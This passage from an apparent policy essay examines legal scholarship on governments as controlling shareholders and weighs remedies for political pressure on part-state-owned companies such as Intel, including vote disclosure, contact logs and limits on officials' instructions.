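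Kahan and Rock then imagine the Treasury in Black's place, controlling both a carmaker and a finance company and pressing the finance company to lend at low rates to the carmaker's customers. The finance company's other shareholders would lose money as before, but Kahan and Rock consider the outcome of any suit against the Treasury very uncertain because of sovereign immunity.

The finance company's directors have no such immunity, so shareholders could still sue them in Delaware. Kahan and Rock advised Delaware's judges to avoid these cases because hearing them would lead to a confrontation with Washington. They suggested using a court rule for suits that lack an essential party. Paisner's suit over the Intel stake could have tested that advice if it had stayed in Delaware's courts.

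This gap in accountability matters most when the government's stake is large. In Delaware, a shareholder with less than half the votes owes the duties that Black owed only if it actually controls the company's decisions. A private investor with 8% of Intel would not normally owe them, so Intel's other shareholders have lost little by having the government as the investor instead. Shareholders would lose far more at a company like General Motors in 2009, or at an AI developer half owned by the state.

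In a second article, *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock (2011) examined ways to keep politics out of a government's shareholdings in the United States and elsewhere. They looked at non-voting stock, independent directors, trusts and separate management companies, and concluded that neither these structures nor the courts "hold much promise for controlling political interference". The remaining options were to invent new forms of accountability or sell the shares quickly. Their conclusion rests on legal analysis and individual cases, not on a count of how often officials interfered, and it concerns controlling stakes. It is still the most direct scholarly judgement on the devices that governments use to limit their own votes.

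J.W. Verret, another law professor, reached similar conclusions about the Treasury. In *Treasury Inc* (2009), he argued that corporate theory was unprepared for the government as a controlling shareholder, and Senators Bob Corker and Mark Warner introduced a bill based on one of his recommendations. He paid more attention to votes than Kahan and Rock did. In *The Bailout through a Public Choice Lens* (2010), he considered how the government was likely to use its voting power to put political pressure on rescued companies.

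Verret also described powers that needed no votes. The government could regulate pay at the companies it had rescued, which Verret (2010) counted as an addition to the control it had from its shares. In *The U.S. Government as Control Shareholder of the Financial and Automotive Sector*, Verret observed that the Treasury could also waive the conditions of a rescue in return for changes in a company's policies. Waivers are particularly convenient because officials can use them without issuing a demand that anyone else would notice. A bank that wants to raise its dividend, for example, has to ask for permission, and the official who grants it can ask for something in return.

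### Whether passive state owners behave differently

There is very little systematic evidence on whether companies perform differently when a state owner votes its shares than when it doesn't. The closest American study is Kole and Mulherin's *The Government as a Shareholder* (1997). It examined 17 companies in which the US government held large stakes during and after the Second World War, mostly because it had seized the shares from enemy owners. The study found no significant difference in performance between these companies and private ones in the same industries. Directors changed unusually often, but senior managers' tenure was relatively stable.

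This is mildly reassuring about government ownership in general. But it is only weak evidence about the companies Washington has bought into since 2025, because the wartime government was a temporary custodian of businesses it had not chosen. With so few companies, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference. It also did not compare voting owners with non-voting ones, so it can't show whether giving up the votes would have changed anything.

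The 2008 rescues look better suited to such a comparison. The government bought non-voting preferred securities in 707 banks, according to Davidoff (2011), and held voting shares in a handful of large companies. A researcher could ask whether the banks changed their lending or replaced their managers less often. But General Motors and Citigroup were much larger than most of those banks and in much deeper trouble, and politicians would have paid them more attention whatever kind of shares the Treasury held. Those factors could easily explain any difference in the results.

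The stakes acquired since 2025 are too new for studies of this kind. CSIS says questions remain about the Commerce Department's influence at Intel, even though the stake is supposed to be passive, but it doesn't try to measure that influence. The federal portfolio may eventually allow a better test, since some stakes carry votes and others are meant not to, but researchers would still have to account for how officials choose which companies get which terms. For now, the arguments on both sides of whether non-voting stakes protect companies from politics rest on reasoning and a few cases.

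### Published votes, contact logs and bans on instructions

Publishing the government's votes would be the easiest remedy, but it would expose the least government influence. It would show whether the Commerce Department keeps its promise at Intel, but would have revealed nothing about Wagoner, Tan, Huang or the car dealers, because no official cast a vote in any of those episodes.

Congress has mostly considered rules on formal control and on the terms of each deal. A telephone call from the White House to a company would not break any rule in the Senate's defence bill. In June 2026 a House member proposed that the Pentagon report its plans for managing each stake and its reasoning on whether to buy, sell or hold (Garcia 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*). The report would be due within ten days of the investment, so it would not cover pressure that began later.

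Garcia's amendment would also bar the Pentagon from investing in a company if the president, the vice president or their close relatives held at least 20% of any class of its equity. That threshold would cover a family business but rarely a listed company. Trump's reported holding in Nvidia at the end of 2025 was worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, a tiny fraction of the company. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments without his involvement.

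A log of contacts would address the problem more directly. Officials and companies would have to record each conversation about the company's business, with the date, the people involved and what they asked for. In the Intel case, the public knows what Shapiro said because Intel took notes, but the notes came out 15 months later, and only because a shareholder had sued. If Intel had been required to publish them within a month, its shareholders could have read them before voting on the directors in May 2026.

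If the log covered only companies in which the government already owned shares, it would have missed the pressure on all three chief executives. It should at least begin when officials first propose a stake. It would also need to cover conversations with customers and suppliers, or it would miss Trump's request to Cook. Even a broad log would miss hints passed on through a friendly investor, and it would add nothing to a demand the president made in public.

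Someone would also have to make people fill it in. A president could claim that his conversations were confidential, so it would be safer to put the main duty on the company. But a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House has reason to leave out a call, and the agencies that might punish it for doing so have answered more directly to the president since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

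A stricter remedy is to forbid officials from instructing a company except by voting at a shareholder meeting. A secretary who ordered Intel to keep a plant open would then be breaking the law. Directors already don't have to obey a shareholder's orders, so the main benefit would be giving them a respectable reason to refuse.

Pressure from officials is hard to ban because they seldom need to give orders. Shapiro accepted that Intel's board could turn the offer down, but added that rejection would have consequences he could not predict. A ban on "instructions" might well not cover such a warning. A ban on all requests would cover it, but would also stop the Pentagon from telling a supplier which chips it needs. If the law exempted contracts, officials could raise their other demands during contract talks.

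A narrower ban might work better. Congress could forbid officials to make a grant, licence or contract depend on who runs a company or how its board votes. This would target that leverage directly, whether or not the government owned shares. Proving a breach would be hard without a written record, so the law would also need to make officials log their contacts with companies.

Another approach, suggested by New Zealand's rule for its pension fund, is to let ministers make requests of a partly state-owned company only in writing and in public. This would suit a minister with a defensible request, such as keeping a defence plant open during a war. It would give less protection to a company whose next grant depended on the same minister, because the directors might agree to the request before the minister wrote it down.
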